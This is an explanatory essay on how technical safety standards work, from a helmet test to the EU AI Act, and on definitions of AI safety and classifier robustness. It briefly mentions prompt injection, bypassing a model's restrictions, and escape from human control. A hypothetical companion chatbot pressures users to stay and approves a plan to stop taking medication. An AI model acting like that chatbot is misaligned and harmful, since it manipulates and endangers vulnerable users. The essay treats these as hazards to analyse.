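# Defining AI safety, measuring robustness and tracing failures: why technical standards for AI are hard to write

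## What does a technical safety standard have to contain?

A technical standard is a document in which a recognised body sets requirements, test methods or processes for a product or an organisation, after the interested parties have reached consensus on them. Screw threads, ladders and pressure vessels all have standards. Many international standards come from ISO (the International Organization for Standardization) and IEC (the International Electrotechnical Commission), two federations of national standards bodies. Standards are normally voluntary. Under ISO/IEC's drafting rules, a standard is binding only when a law or a contract refers to it and makes it so.

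Legislators often make such references so that a law can state an aim and leave the technical work to engineers. The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, takes this approach. It requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity from "high-risk" AI systems, which are those that could significantly harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights. It leaves the technical detail to standards. How hard that detail is to write depends on what a safety standard has to contain, and older product industries have fairly definite rules about this.

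### The six parts

ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for committees that draft standards, defines the basic terms. Harm is injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm, and risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. Safety is "freedom from risk which is not tolerable", and what is tolerable in a given context depends on the current values of society. A safe product can therefore still carry some risk, and the guide advises drafters to avoid using "safe" or "safety" as an adjective where they can, for example by writing "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet". People who work on AI use "safety" in several competing senses.

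According to the guide, a standard that sets performance requirements should list the risks to be controlled, state a clear performance requirement for each control measure, and give a detailed method for checking compliance. For example, it might require a mobile machine travelling at 20 km/h to stop within a stated number of metres. The drafting rules allow only requirements that someone can objectively verify, which excludes wording such as "sufficiently strong". They also forbid drafters from specifying a product's reliability or lifetime unless they know a test that can confirm it in a reasonably short time. This would exclude many of the numerical failure rates that people propose for AI.

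A technical safety standard has to contain six parts: a scope stating what the standard covers, a hazard, a measurable property, a test method, an acceptance threshold and a procedure for products that fail.

### A worked example: the bicycle helmet

The US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) regulates bicycle helmets through a rule it derived from existing voluntary standards. Compliance is mandatory, but the rule contains what an ordinary product standard does.

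A technical safety standard has to define its scope. CPSC's *Safety Standard for Bicycle Helmets* (1998) covers any headgear that a firm markets, openly or by implication, as protection for a cyclist's head. An earlier proposal also covered helmets that people might foreseeably wear on a bicycle. CPSC dropped that provision after Bell Sports, a manufacturer, objected that it would include baseball and roller hockey helmets.

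The **hazard** is a blow to the head in a fall or a crash. In the United States, 907 cyclists died in 1993. Research at the time found head injuries in about 60% of cycling deaths.

**Measurable property.** CPSC chose the peak acceleration of the head during the impact, in multiples of *g*, the acceleration due to gravity. A metal headform with an accelerometer at its centre of gravity takes the place of the rider. To reason about the choice, CPSC treated the helmet's foam liner as a spring. For a head of mass *m* that arrives at speed *V*, and a liner of stiffness *k*:

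peak acceleration = *V* √(*k*/*m*)

crushing distance = *V* √(*m*/*k*)

Peak deceleration multiplied by the distance the liner crushes equals *V*², where *V* is the impact speed, so a gentler stop from a given speed always requires a thicker liner. At the test speed of 6.2 metres per second, the liner crushes by about 13 mm if the peak is 300 g and about 16 mm if it is 250 g.

**Test method.** The laboratory takes eight helmets of each size and keeps two at room temperature, two in the cold, two in heat and two under water. It straps each helmet to the headform and drops it down a rail or wire onto a steel anvil. The drop is 2 metres onto a flat anvil and 1.2 metres onto a hemispherical or kerb-shaped one. The testers choose impact points above a line marked on the helmet to test the worst case. At the start and end of each day, they check their instruments by dropping an aluminium sphere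 onto a rubber pad. The readings must lie between 380 g and 425 g, and within 20 g of one another. When manufacturers objected to a draft that allowed only the rail, CPSC organised a comparison across seven laboratories. It found no significant difference between rail and wire under the conditions allowed in the final rule, so CPSC accepted both.

**Acceptance threshold.** A helmet fails if any sample reads above 300 g under any of the test conditions. CPSC had considered 250 g and a lighter headform for children under five, whose skulls are more flexible. A softer liner would protect them better in a mild crash, but in a severe one it would crush flat and stop working. To choose, CPSC needed to know whether young children were being injured in helmets with barely dented liners or flattened ones. It had no data on either, and it kept 300 g for everyone. Even for a product as simple as a helmet,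 the threshold rests partly on judgement. But the parties agreed on the scale and the physics, and they knew which measurements would settle the argument. They also had an outside check from a 1996 study of about 3,400 injured cyclists in the Seattle area, in which helmet use was associated with a 69% lower risk of head injury.

A technical safety standard has to contain a procedure for failures. If testing suggests that a bicycle helmet may not comply, the manufacturer cannot certify any helmet from that production lot until it is reasonably likely that no noncompliant helmets remain, and it must destroy or alter any it finds. It must also keep records of each failure and its response for at least three years. Noncompliant helmets that still reach buyers are subject to recall. CPSC's *Cipton Recalls Bicycle Helmets Due to Risk of Serious Injury or Death*, of 19 November 2026, covers 16,730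 youth helmets that did not meet the impact, stability and certification requirements; owners cut the straps, send in a photograph and get a refund. According to CPSC's *Bicycle Helmets Business Guidance*, every helmet's label must also disclose the remaining risk by warning that no helmet can protect against all possible impacts.

The same six headings are harder to fill in for a general-purpose chatbot. A committee could simply declare the scope, as CPSC did, although people use the same chatbot for homework, legal questions and companionship. The list of hazards would be long and contested. Nobody has found a property that relates to a chatbot's harms the way peak acceleration relates to head injury. A test can only sample the prompts that people might type, and the same prompt may produce a different answer on the next run. There is no agreed pass mark. When a chatbot fails, its developer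 has no faulty production lot to withdraw, because every copy runs the same software. The developer also may not know which part of the product caused the failure.

### Performance or process, horizontal or vertical

The helmet rule is a performance standard. It sets a result that the product must reach in a stated test and lets the manufacturer use any material to reach it. ISO/IEC prefer this type where possible. In their example, a standard for a table should specify how much load and tilt the table must withstand, rather than require four wooden legs. They also want drafters to replace most manufacturing requirements with tests on the finished product, with exceptions for products such as pressure vessels, where someone may have to inspect the manufacturing itself.

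A process standard sets out what an organisation must do and record. The best-known AI standard, ISO/IEC 42001 of 2023, is a process standard that describes a management system for organisations that develop or use AI. In practice, the two types differ in who does the risk assessment, which ISO/IEC treat as the critical issue for drafters. Either the committee assesses known hazards itself and writes the result into the standard, as CPSC did for helmets, or it tells manufacturers how to assess the hazards they identify, as in the medical device standard ISO 14971.

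European AI standards lean towards the second arrangement, partly for technical reasons. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a brief from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, says that standards may be unable to prescribe accuracy metrics and thresholds for every high-risk system, or a way of measuring robustness for every system. It proposes general requirements for how a provider (the company that puts the system on the market) chooses its metrics and thresholds, and for the evidence it keeps to show that they are appropriate. Written this way, the helmet rule would require each manufacturer to pick a suitable impact limit and document its reasons. Medical devices show that this approach can work, but it allows two providers to comply while holding their products to different limits, and it requires an inspector to judge the provider's reasoning as well as check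 the measurement.

Standards also differ in breadth. A horizontal standard applies to all AI systems, while a vertical one applies to a single sector or use, such as medical imaging or recruitment. Older safety standards have a similar hierarchy, from basic standards with general principles down to standards for one product, and each level refers to the more general ones for what it shares with others. The JRC expects a small number of horizontal standards to carry the core requirements of the AI Act, with additions for particular sectors or techniques, such as computer vision. Broad standards are harder to tie to a specific test. A drop test is informative because it concerns only helmets, and a committee writing one standard for both credit scoring and exam marking has no comparable test that fits both.

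### Model, system and agent

A standard must also specify whether it covers a model, a system, an agent or something else. A model is a large set of numbers, fixed by training on data, that turns an input into an output. A system is a product built around one or more models, with instructions, filters, data sources and a user interface. An agent is a system in which the model chooses and carries out a series of actions, such as running code or sending messages, with little human input between them. One model may be used in thousands of systems, so testing the model alone may reveal little about a product with good filters or an agent with access to a company's email.

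The official definitions are not much help here. *The International AI Standards Landscape*, a set of slides from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists four definitions of AI, including one from ISO/IEC's terminology standard, and comments that there is "no perfectly crisp, clean distinction". None of the four defines an agent. The European standards are written for AI systems. As JRC explain, they should apply to high-risk systems that contain a general-purpose model, but they do not cover the separate duties the AI Act places on the developers of such models. The European Commission has endorsed a voluntary code of practice for those duties.

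### Who writes AI standards, and how

Most international AI standards come from ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, a joint committee of ISO and IEC. Its European counterpart is JTC 21, which the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021. In July 2026, SC 42 had 44 published documents and 48 in development, while JTC 21 had 18 published and 35 in development, according to *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards portal, Portail Qualité. The two programmes overlap because European committees can adopt an international standard outright.

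NIST, a US government agency, publishes voluntary guidance such as its AI Risk Management Framework, but it is one participant among many in the American bodies that write formal standards. Since those bodies are slow and draw on a narrow circle of experts, NIST is trying out "zero drafts". It picks a topic, publishes an outline, collects comments from anyone, writes a full draft and then submits it to a standards body, which can start from an advanced text. NIST has also ranked topics by readiness, and its ranking gives more grounds for optimism than the JRC brief. It lists methods and metrics for testing AI among the topics that are urgently needed and ready for standardisation. In its view, conformity assessment (the check that a product meets its requirements) and datasets for testing need more scientific work first, and interpretability needs foundational research.

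At ISO and IEC, a formal standard starts as a new work item proposal, which the committee decides whether to take up. Experts nominated by the national bodies write a committee draft and revise it in response to the committee's comments. The enquiry draft then goes to all the national bodies, which can consult the public at home, and the final draft goes to a vote. CEN and CENELEC follow much the same path and mark a draft "prEN" until it becomes an "EN", a European standard. Consensus here means the absence of sustained opposition on important points; it does not require unanimity.

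A committee that cannot produce a full standard can publish a lesser document instead. ISO and IEC allow a Technical Specification when support is insufficient or the subject is still under technical development, and a Technical Report when the committee only wants to publish information. The choice has legal consequences in Europe, because a document that contains only guidance cannot support the presumption of conformity.

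### How a voluntary standard gains legal force

A harmonised standard is a European standard that the European Commission has requested in support of a law. The request states which legal requirements the standard should cover. CEN and CENELEC write and publish the standard. The Commission then checks it against the law and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. Once it is cited, authorities presume that a system that meets the standard also meets the legal requirements it covers (the "presumption of conformity"). A provider may ignore the standard and prove compliance another way, but if it follows the standard, an authority that doubts the system has to show that it does not conform.

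The presumption of conformity applies only to the legal requirements that a standard covers. The European Commission's *Draft standardisation request amending implementing decision C(2023)3215* (2025) requires each standard to include an annex, Annex Z, that matches its clauses to provisions of the AI Act and lists what the standard does not cover. The draft also calls, "where applicable", for test procedures and objectively verifiable criteria. According to the draft, no one had previously written such detailed specifications for identifying and reducing risks to fundamental rights.

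The 2023 request covers ten subjects. The right-hand column gives the matching document, by title, from the major JTC 21 projects that Portail Qualité listed in July 2026.

| Subject | AI Act provision | JTC 21 document |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Article 9 | prEN 18228 |
| Governance and quality of datasets | Article 10 | prEN 18284 |
| Record-keeping through logging | Article 12 | prEN 18229-1 |
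| Transparency and information for users | Article 13 | prEN 18229-2 |
| Human oversight | Article 14 | prEN 18229-3 |
| Accuracy | Article 15(3) | prEN 18281 (computer vision only) |
| Robustness | Article 15(4) | none under that title |
| Cybersecurity | Article 15(5) | prEN 18282 |
| Quality management, including monitoring after sale | Article 17 | EN 18286:2026 (published) |
| Conformity assessment | no single article | prEN 18285 |

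The one published standard in the table is a process standard. JTC 21 could not simply adopt ISO/IEC 42001 instead because, according to the European Commission, its goals and definitions do not match the quality management system that the Act requires. The draft request gives the committee little guidance on the technical subjects. The Commission defines accuracy as a system's capability to perform the task for which its provider designed it, and asks for suitable metrics "where justified". For robustness, it asks for specifications that cover Article 15(4) in full, but does not name a property to measure or a test.

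## What counts as AI safety?

A standards committee cannot list hazards until it has decided which harms count, and people who work on AI disagree about that. Some would include bias, such as a recruitment tool marking down women's applications, while others use "safety" only for disasters that could kill millions. The choice affects which tests a standard contains and which companies must run them.

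### Six definitions

ISO/IEC defines safety as freedom from intolerable risk. That definition suits ladders and helmets, but it does not obviously cover a scoring system that wrongly refuses someone a loan. The EU AI Act does cover this case, because it protects fundamental rights, such as privacy and freedom from discrimination, as well as health and safety. Under the Act, discrimination counts as a rights problem rather than a safety problem, but the committees writing European standards have to deal with both.

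According to Lin, Sun and Shroff's *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025), AI researchers from the mid-2000s used "AI safety" mainly for the problem of keeping a hypothetical machine of human-level or greater intelligence beneficial and under control. This use of "safety" to mean preventing catastrophe is still common. David Dalrymple and colleagues (2024), for example, describe the AI safety problem as the possibility that sufficiently advanced systems threaten humanity's survival or permanently disempower it.

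In 2016 Dario Amodei and colleagues tied the term more closely to existing technology. Their paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which set much of the field's early technical agenda, was about "unintended and harmful behavior that may emerge from poor design". One of their examples was a cleaning robot that knocks over a vase because that is the quickest way to clean the room. They treated protection against malicious people as a separate but related field.

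A fifth view is that AI safety is a branch of safety engineering, which identifies the hazards of an engineered system, estimates how likely each one is and recommends ways to reduce the total risk. On this view, work counts as AI safety only to the extent that it applies these methods. Many authors make only the weaker claim that AI developers should borrow them.

*What Is AI Safety?*, by the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), gives the broadest definition. A research project belongs to AI safety exactly when it aims to prevent or reduce harm of any kind from the development or use of AI systems. This definition excludes some work that may still be valuable, such as research on who may legitimately hold power over AI, on justice for people whom AI has already harmed, or on using AI to help people flourish.

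### The argument for counting every harm

Harding and Kirk-Giannini expect most researchers to accept their definition when asked, but argue that in practice researchers follow a narrower one, which pushes studies of bias, misinformation and privacy to the edge of the field or out of it. To settle the matter, they ask which concept of AI safety would be most useful to have, rather than how the term is used. In their view, the concept should explain why the field's central research programmes belong together and help reduce the harm that AI causes.

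They start with the explanatory job. Most technical safety work consists of experiments on existing models, and the methods mostly apply regardless of the size of the harm. Research on interpreting a model's internal workings, for instance, applies to minor faults as well as dangerous ones. Small and large harms can also share a cause. A language model produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because its training text contained such material. Defining safety as preventing catastrophe would split this work in two, and defining it as engineering would exclude theoretical work that the field regards as central, such as the argument that intelligent agents with very different goals would all have reason to seek power. They add that any definition broader than harm prevention would group together projects with nothing to unify them.

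For the practical job, Harding and Kirk-Giannini compare three imaginary research communities. The first ranks projects only by how much harm they are likely to prevent, and politicians choose which of its experts to consult on the same basis. The second considers only catastrophic harm from future systems, and the third considers only projects that use engineering methods. Harding and Kirk-Giannini conclude that the two restricted communities would prevent less harm, since each would automatically pass over some good projects and some knowledgeable people. They also object that members of the catastrophe-only community would have to explain how each experiment on a present-day model bears on future systems, and that the people most willing to do this already share the community's outlook. They add that companies could talk about distant catastrophes while resisting rules for the products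 they sell now.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that in a community with such broad interests, work on catastrophe would lose only its automatic priority. The community would still choose that work if it prevented more harm than the alternatives. They suspect it would not, and in that case they think the broader community would do more for safety than one that puts catastrophe first. They want research on catastrophe and on other harms presented at the same conferences, and they want AI companies to stop running separate "ethics" and "safety" teams.

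The practical half of this argument is weaker than it looks, because it relies on a ranking that real funders and committees cannot produce. A community that correctly ranks every project by the harm it prevents will, by definition, do at least as well as one that does the same under a restriction. But there is no accepted way to compare a slightly lower chance of human extinction with a few thousand fairer hiring decisions, and a body that tries may end up favouring whatever is easiest to count. The explanatory half is stronger, and it matters for standards because if two harms have the same cause, one requirement on training data may reduce both.

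### The argument for something narrower

Harding and Kirk-Giannini are defining a field of research, which can be broad. But a standard needs requirements that someone can verify, so the narrower definitions suit it better.

The best reason to treat catastrophe separately is that nobody can correct it afterwards. The helmet rule allows for some failures because a manufacturer can recall a bad batch and a regulator can learn from injuries. Neither is possible after a catastrophe, and there are no injury statistics for setting a threshold in advance. A committee that handles all harms together will probably spend its time on the ones with data. The shared causes that Harding and Kirk-Giannini point to don't remove this difference, because harms with the same cause may still need very different evidence.

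Defining safety as the absence of unintended behaviour lets engineers compare what a system does with what its designers meant it to do. But the definition leaves out harmful behaviour that designers sometimes intend or at least accept, as may be the case when a video feed keeps people watching until three in the morning.

An advantage of safety engineering is that auditors already know how to check it, as they do for medical devices. Harding and Kirk-Giannini object that it has no analogue for harm from autonomous AI agents. This is a good reason to develop new methods for agents, but engineers would presumably still begin by identifying hazards and estimating risks. An engineering definition also excludes theoretical work, but this matters less for a product standard than for a research field, since a standard could not require a manufacturer to do philosophical research.

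### Safety and security

Lin and colleagues at Ohio State University want to narrow "safety" in another way, by separating it from "security" according to intent. In their definitions, a safe AI system avoids causing unintended harm despite uncertainty about its inputs, goals, training data or conditions of use. A secure system withstands intentional attacks on its data, algorithms or operations, and stays confidential, intact and available during them.

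They illustrate the difference with a message that Alice sends to Bob over a noisy line. Alice can attach a checksum, a short number calculated from the message, and Bob can recalculate it to check whether noise has corrupted the message. The checksum is useless against Eve, an attacker who can change the message and attach a new checksum to match. To stop her, Alice needs a code calculated with a secret key she shares only with Bob. The two threats also need different tests. An engineer can measure how often noise corrupts a message by sending many messages, but that average is of little use in predicting whether Eve will succeed, because she will look for the one alteration that gets through.

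The same car can have a safety fault, such as cameras that fail in a sudden downpour, and a security fault, such as brakes that hackers can disable remotely, and the resulting crashes may look the same. Robustness, one part of safety, also matters for security, because both weather and attackers can change a system's input. Safety and security can also conflict, since training a model to resist attacks may make it less accurate on ordinary inputs.

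Misuse is the hardest case to classify as safety or security. Lin and colleagues call it a safety failure if a chatbot gives wrong medical advice because of gaps in its training and a patient relies on it. They call it a security failure if an attacker uses prompt injection (text crafted to override a model's instructions) to get malicious code out of the chatbot. Suppose instead that someone simply asks for malicious code and the chatbot writes it. The user means harm, which points to security, but has not broken into anything, and the system's data and operations are intact. Lin and colleagues' summary for chatbots lists avoiding "inherently harmful instructions" under safety and preventing misuse to generate malicious code under security, so this request belongs under both.

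The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a scientific assessment led by Yoshua Bengio, separates safety from security differently. It counts preventing the use of AI for "nefarious purposes" as safety, and reserves "security" for resistance to technical interference, such as cyberattacks or leaks of a model's source code. This makes misuse easier to classify, but safety is then no longer only about accidents. The classification matters for standards because JTC 21 has separate projects on cybersecurity and risk management. A test of whether users can bypass a model's restrictions through prompts could belong to either project, both or neither.

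### How the institutes changed their names

Governments also use "security" to mean national security. On 14 February 2025 the UK's AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, became the AI Security Institute. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the new name reflects a focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute gained a criminal misuse team, which works with the interior ministry, and the government said the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

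It is less clear how much else changed. In the same announcement, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said that it had focused on security from the start. Ten days later, a ministerial statement (reproduced by Parallel Parliament, 2025) warned of risks "from the models themselves" as well as from malicious users, so the older worry about uncontrollable systems stayed within the remit. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* took the change more seriously, as a turn towards using advanced AI in defence, where the models' own cyber vulnerabilities could threaten national security. The AI Security Institute, now part of the Cabinet Office, currently describes its mission as giving governments a scientific understanding of "the risks posed by advanced AI", which would fit either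 name. Much of its work falls outside Lin and colleagues' definition of AI security, because it concerns what people can do with a model that is functioning normally.

On 3 June 2025 the U.S. Department of Commerce announced in its *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), still within NIST. Lutnick complained that officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. The department told the centre to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", look for backdoors in foreign models, help industry write voluntary standards, and oppose "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad. The word "demonstrable" seems to leave less room for harms that nobody has yet observed, although the weapons risks on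 the list could be catastrophic.

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an order for federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). The new term did not yet have a legal definition, and the president's science adviser had 60 days to draft one, according to Stanciuc's *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (2026). By 12 October CAISI had become CAISSI. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* introduces the centre in almost the same words as before, with "SI systems" in place of "AI systems".

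The centre's independence is now in doubt too. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), the Associated Press found in November that officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), summarising the same investigation, reported that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. The centre still issues guidance, and NIST is taking comments until 22 February 2027 on a CAISSI draft about how to evaluate "uplift", the extra ability that a model gives its user.

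NIST's consortium of outside organisations shows the change of wording most plainly. NIST's *Federal Register Notice* of November 2023 founded it to develop measurement techniques that would promote the "responsible use of safe and trustworthy AI", and more than 280 organisations joined. On 29 May 2026 NIST renamed the AI Safety Institute Consortium the NIST AI Consortium, and the same techniques are now meant to promote "the development and use of AI". According to NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*, members may publicly describe the aim as "innovative and secure" development and use, but may not go beyond the approved text.

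The work has changed less than the wording. NIST expects much of the earlier programme to continue, and it has restarted the consortium's group on chemical and biological security. Another of the six groups still has "Bias Effects" in its name, though it is to study misinformation, leaks of sensitive information, faulty reasoning and susceptibility to attack. A committee that wants its standard to outlast a change of government would do better to name hazards such as these than to rely on the word "safety".

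### Saying how a system could fail

Whichever harms a committee chooses, it must also define what counts as causing them. David Manheim, an AI policy researcher, made this point in a 2023 essay. Engineers verify a product by comparing it with its requirements, so it must be possible for the product to fail them. A metal rod, for example, has a rated load, temperature range and period of use, and it has failed if it bends too far within those limits. Language models have no comparable specification, and their uses are open-ended. Developers can hire people to attack a model and look for known kinds of failure, but nobody has listed what the model must never do or where customers must not use it. Manheim concluded that it is confused to call such a model safe, and that a company that releases one without stated uses and a relevant test has released an unsafe model.

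Several people who replied accepted the worry but rejected the conclusion. One pointed out that a rod is equally strong whether or not a standard for it exists. Using an untested rod in a car may be foolish, but the standard affects only what people know about the rod's strength. Another observed that people can discuss when a grizzly bear is safe to be near even though no standard exists for grizzly bears.

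Another objection was that people recognise some dangerous behaviour when they see it, so a determined but unsuccessful attempt to provoke it should raise confidence somewhat, even without a written definition. The example was a test in which an outside group tried and failed to get OpenAI's GPT-4 to do dangerous things. One respondent also doubted that the comparison with rods could work, because language models have no equivalent of the few numbers that describe nearly everything a rod does. Another thought standards for AI were both impossible and unnecessary, since industries that have standards still drift into accidents. Manheim answered that such accidents show only that standards are not sufficient.

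During the exchange, Manheim accepted a distinction between what is true of a system and what people know about it, and offered the narrower claim that if nobody can say in what specific way a system might be unsafe, nobody can claim it is safe in that way. The examples of the rod and the bear don't refute this version. It is also the one that matters for standards, because a certificate of conformity is a claim someone makes about a product. It fits ISO/IEC's advice to avoid "safe" as an adjective, and it doesn't require a complete list of failures. A developer could honestly report that a model had passed a test for help with chemical weapons and say nothing about its medical advice.

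### One chatbot under four definitions

Suppose a company licenses a language model from a large developer, gives it a name, a personality and a memory of past conversations, and sells it as a companion. To keep subscribers, the company has tuned the chatbot to ask them to stay longer whenever they say goodnight. One subscriber is a 15-year-old who now talks to the chatbot for four hours a day. Another has told it they plan to stop taking prescribed medication, and it has warmly agreed.

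| Definition of safety | Main hazards | Suitable tests | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unintended harmful behaviour | Agreeing with the medication plan; other replies the designers did not want | Simulated conversations, scored against the designers' stated intentions | Whoever trained the faulty behaviour: the companion company or the model developer |
| No catastrophe | Help with weapons; escape from human control | Expert tests of the underlying model, without the companion personality | The model developer |
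| No harm of any kind | All of these, plus dependence, isolation, loss of privacy and wasted money | Conversation tests, plus studies that follow users for months | Both companies, and perhaps schools, parents and regulators |
| Protection of health, safety and fundamental rights | Bad medical advice, damage to a child's health, exposure of intimate conversations, discrimination | A documented risk assessment, with checks on replies, data handling and treatment of different groups | The provider that puts the chatbot on the market |

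The definitions differ most on the goodnight message. It does what the company designed it to do, so an engineer looking for unintended behaviour would record no fault. A specialist in catastrophic risk would have no reason to look at it. Under Harding and Kirk-Giannini's definition it is clearly a candidate for investigation, because taxonomies of AI harm already include users' excessive reliance on a model. To find out whether it does damage, researchers would need to compare people who receive the message with similar people who don't over time, because a laboratory cannot measure loneliness from transcripts alone.

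The medication reply is easier to classify, since three of the four definitions count it as a failure, but the remedy still depends on the definition. The companion company might blame the licensed model, while the model's developer might blame the instruction to be agreeable. An engineer would want to know which was right before saying who had to fix the problem. The European definition makes the provider of the finished product responsible for the assessment either way.

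If someone stole the stored conversations, the boundary between safety and security would also matter. Lin and colleagues would assign that hazard to a security team, but a committee concerned with fundamental rights would have to keep it on its list, because the subscribers lose their privacy whatever the thief intended.

The European definition covers most of what could go wrong here, but it might not lead to a test. A companion sold for entertainment would probably not count as high-risk under the AI Act, so the harmonised standards on accuracy and robustness would not apply to it, even if everyone agreed that it was harming the 15-year-old.

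## What is robustness, and how is it measured in a classifier?

If a system counts as high-risk, its provider has to make it robust, and somebody has to test whether it is. Classifiers are the easiest systems to test. A classifier sorts each input into one of a fixed list of categories, such as "tumour" or "no tumour", so each answer is either right or wrong. Researchers have spent more than a decade measuring how changes to the input affect those answers. They now have several usable measures, but a classifier can do well on one and badly on another.

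### Robustness of what, and to what?

*Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) notes that an ISO/IEC technical report calls an AI system robust if it keeps working equally well "under any circumstances". Nobody can test a product under all circumstances, and the definition doesn't specify which kind of performance matters or how much of it a system may lose.

Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, fill these gaps with four terms. The *target* is whatever should stay stable, usually the system's performance in use. The *modifier* is whatever changes, such as the scanner that produces the images. The *domain* is the set of changes that count, and the *tolerance* is how far the target may move. A target *T* is robust to a modifier *M* if, for every setting *m* in the domain,

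d(*T*, *T* | do(*M* = *m*)) ≤ α

Here do(*M* = *m*) means that someone sets the modifier to *m*, d is a distance between two values of the target, and α is the tolerance.

Suppose a chest X-ray classifier is 94% accurate on images from the scanner its developers used. A hospital owns four other models of scanner and will tolerate a change of two percentage points. The classifier is robust for this hospital if its accuracy is between 92% and 96% on each of the four. If the hospital then buys a fifth scanner and accuracy falls to 85% on it, the classifier is no longer robust for this hospital, even though nobody has altered it.

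A safety standard should limit only losses in accuracy. Under this definition, a rise to 97% would count as a failure because d is a distance. The standard should also include an accuracy requirement, because a classifier that was 50% accurate on every scanner would meet the robustness requirement even with a tolerance of zero.

A classifier's measured robustness also depends on the metric chosen. Tamponi and colleagues describe a filter that selects videos suitable for children. Its precision is the share of the videos it shows that are harmless, and its recall is the share of all harmless videos that it shows. The filter needs high precision but can accept lower recall, because hiding a few harmless videos does little damage. Suppose it judges 1,000 videos, 100 of them harmful. On clear copies, it lets through 10 harmful videos and blocks 40 harmless ones. On blurred copies, it lets through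 40 harmful videos and blocks 10 harmless ones. Its accuracy is 95% in both cases, so by that metric it is perfectly robust to blur, even though four times as many harmful videos reach children. A shop that wants to spot thieves might instead prioritize recall and accept some false alarms.

Modifiers vary even more. Freiesleben and Grote collect several real failures:

- A pneumonia classifier relied on hooks visible at the edges of the X-rays, which would not be there in another hospital.
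- A classifier for diabetic eye disease matched certified specialists during development, but in Thai clinics it could not grade many of the images because the lighting was poor.
- A coloured patch placed in a scene disabled the part of a self-driving car's vision that tracks motion.
- A model that estimated the risk of loan defaults started out fair, but within months it disadvantaged marginalised groups, because more privileged applicants had learned how to game it.

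Developers would call each of these a robustness problem, but a test for one would not detect the others. Freiesleben and Grote point out that which one to test for depends on the user. A car maker has to worry about attackers. An epidemiologist who forecasts the spread of a virus can probably ignore them, but has to worry that people will change their behaviour in response to the forecast.

### What Article 15 leaves open

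According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, the AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently throughout their lives. They must also be "as resilient as possible regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies" in the system or its surroundings, especially those caused by interaction with people or other systems. The article lists backups and fail-safe plans as one way to achieve this. If a system keeps learning after sale, its provider must also guard against feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs.

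In Freiesleben and Grote's terms, this text names some modifiers and little else. It does not specify which aspect of performance must stay stable, how severe a fault the system must survive or how much performance it may lose. "As resilient as possible" is especially awkward for a tester because making a system more resilient usually requires spending money or giving up accuracy, so what is possible depends on how much of either the provider is willing to give up.

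Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires providers to state accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use, and Article 13 requires the instructions to cover robustness as well. But neither article names a measure of robustness, so two providers could report results that a buyer cannot compare. Article 15 requires the Commission to encourage new benchmarks and methods for measuring accuracy and robustness, which suggests that legislators knew the measurements were missing.

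Article 15 puts "adversarial examples", inputs designed to make a model fail, under cybersecurity rather than robustness, although computer scientists have studied robustness to them more than any other kind. In the European programme, they would presumably fall under the cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282, while accidental changes such as bad lighting belong to the robustness requirement.

### Two disease classifiers, two tests

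Two similar products can need different tests. Tamponi and colleagues compare two studies that trained a convolutional neural network, a common type of image classifier, to detect disease.

Developers trained a network to detect kidney cancer in microscope images of stained tissue, using an American archive, The Cancer Genome Atlas, and tested it on images from the University of Aachen. To measure its robustness to deliberate manipulation, they ran six kinds of attack at three strengths each, and retrained the network in two ways to resist them. They reported the share of attacks that produced a wrong answer (the attack success rate) and the AUROC before and after. AUROC is the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen sick patient a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one.

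The other network was built to detect tuberculosis in chest X-rays. Its developers trained it on images from a hospital in Shenzhen, then tested it on other Shenzhen images and on a collection from the US National Institutes of Health. They took robustness to mean that the AUROC should hold up in a different population, and they ran no attacks.

Tamponi and colleagues conclude that small differences in assumptions lead to very different evaluations, and that a general standard cannot choose between them. The comparison supports this, but the choice of test also depended on which threat worried each team. The kidney network moved between an American archive and a German hospital, so its developers could have treated distribution shift as the main threat, while someone could have attacked the X-ray network. A standard that let each provider choose its own perturbations would probably accept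 either study as it stands, and neither provider would learn how its product handles the other threat.

The tuberculosis test also uses two definitions of a positive case. The Shenzhen images came from confirmed cases, while the American ones showed features associated with tuberculosis. If the AUROC fell, the cause might be the new population or the looser definition, and the AUROC alone would not be enough to tell which.

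### Accuracy under the worst small change

The measure that researchers use most for attacks is robust accuracy. For *n* test images *xᵢ* with correct labels *yᵢ*, and a classifier *f*, it is

robust accuracy = (1/*n*) Σᵢ min over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of **1**[*f*(*xᵢ* + δ) = *yᵢ*]

The change to the image is δ, and ε limits its size. The bracket equals 1 if the classifier is right and 0 if it is wrong, so an image counts only if the classifier gets it right after every permitted change.

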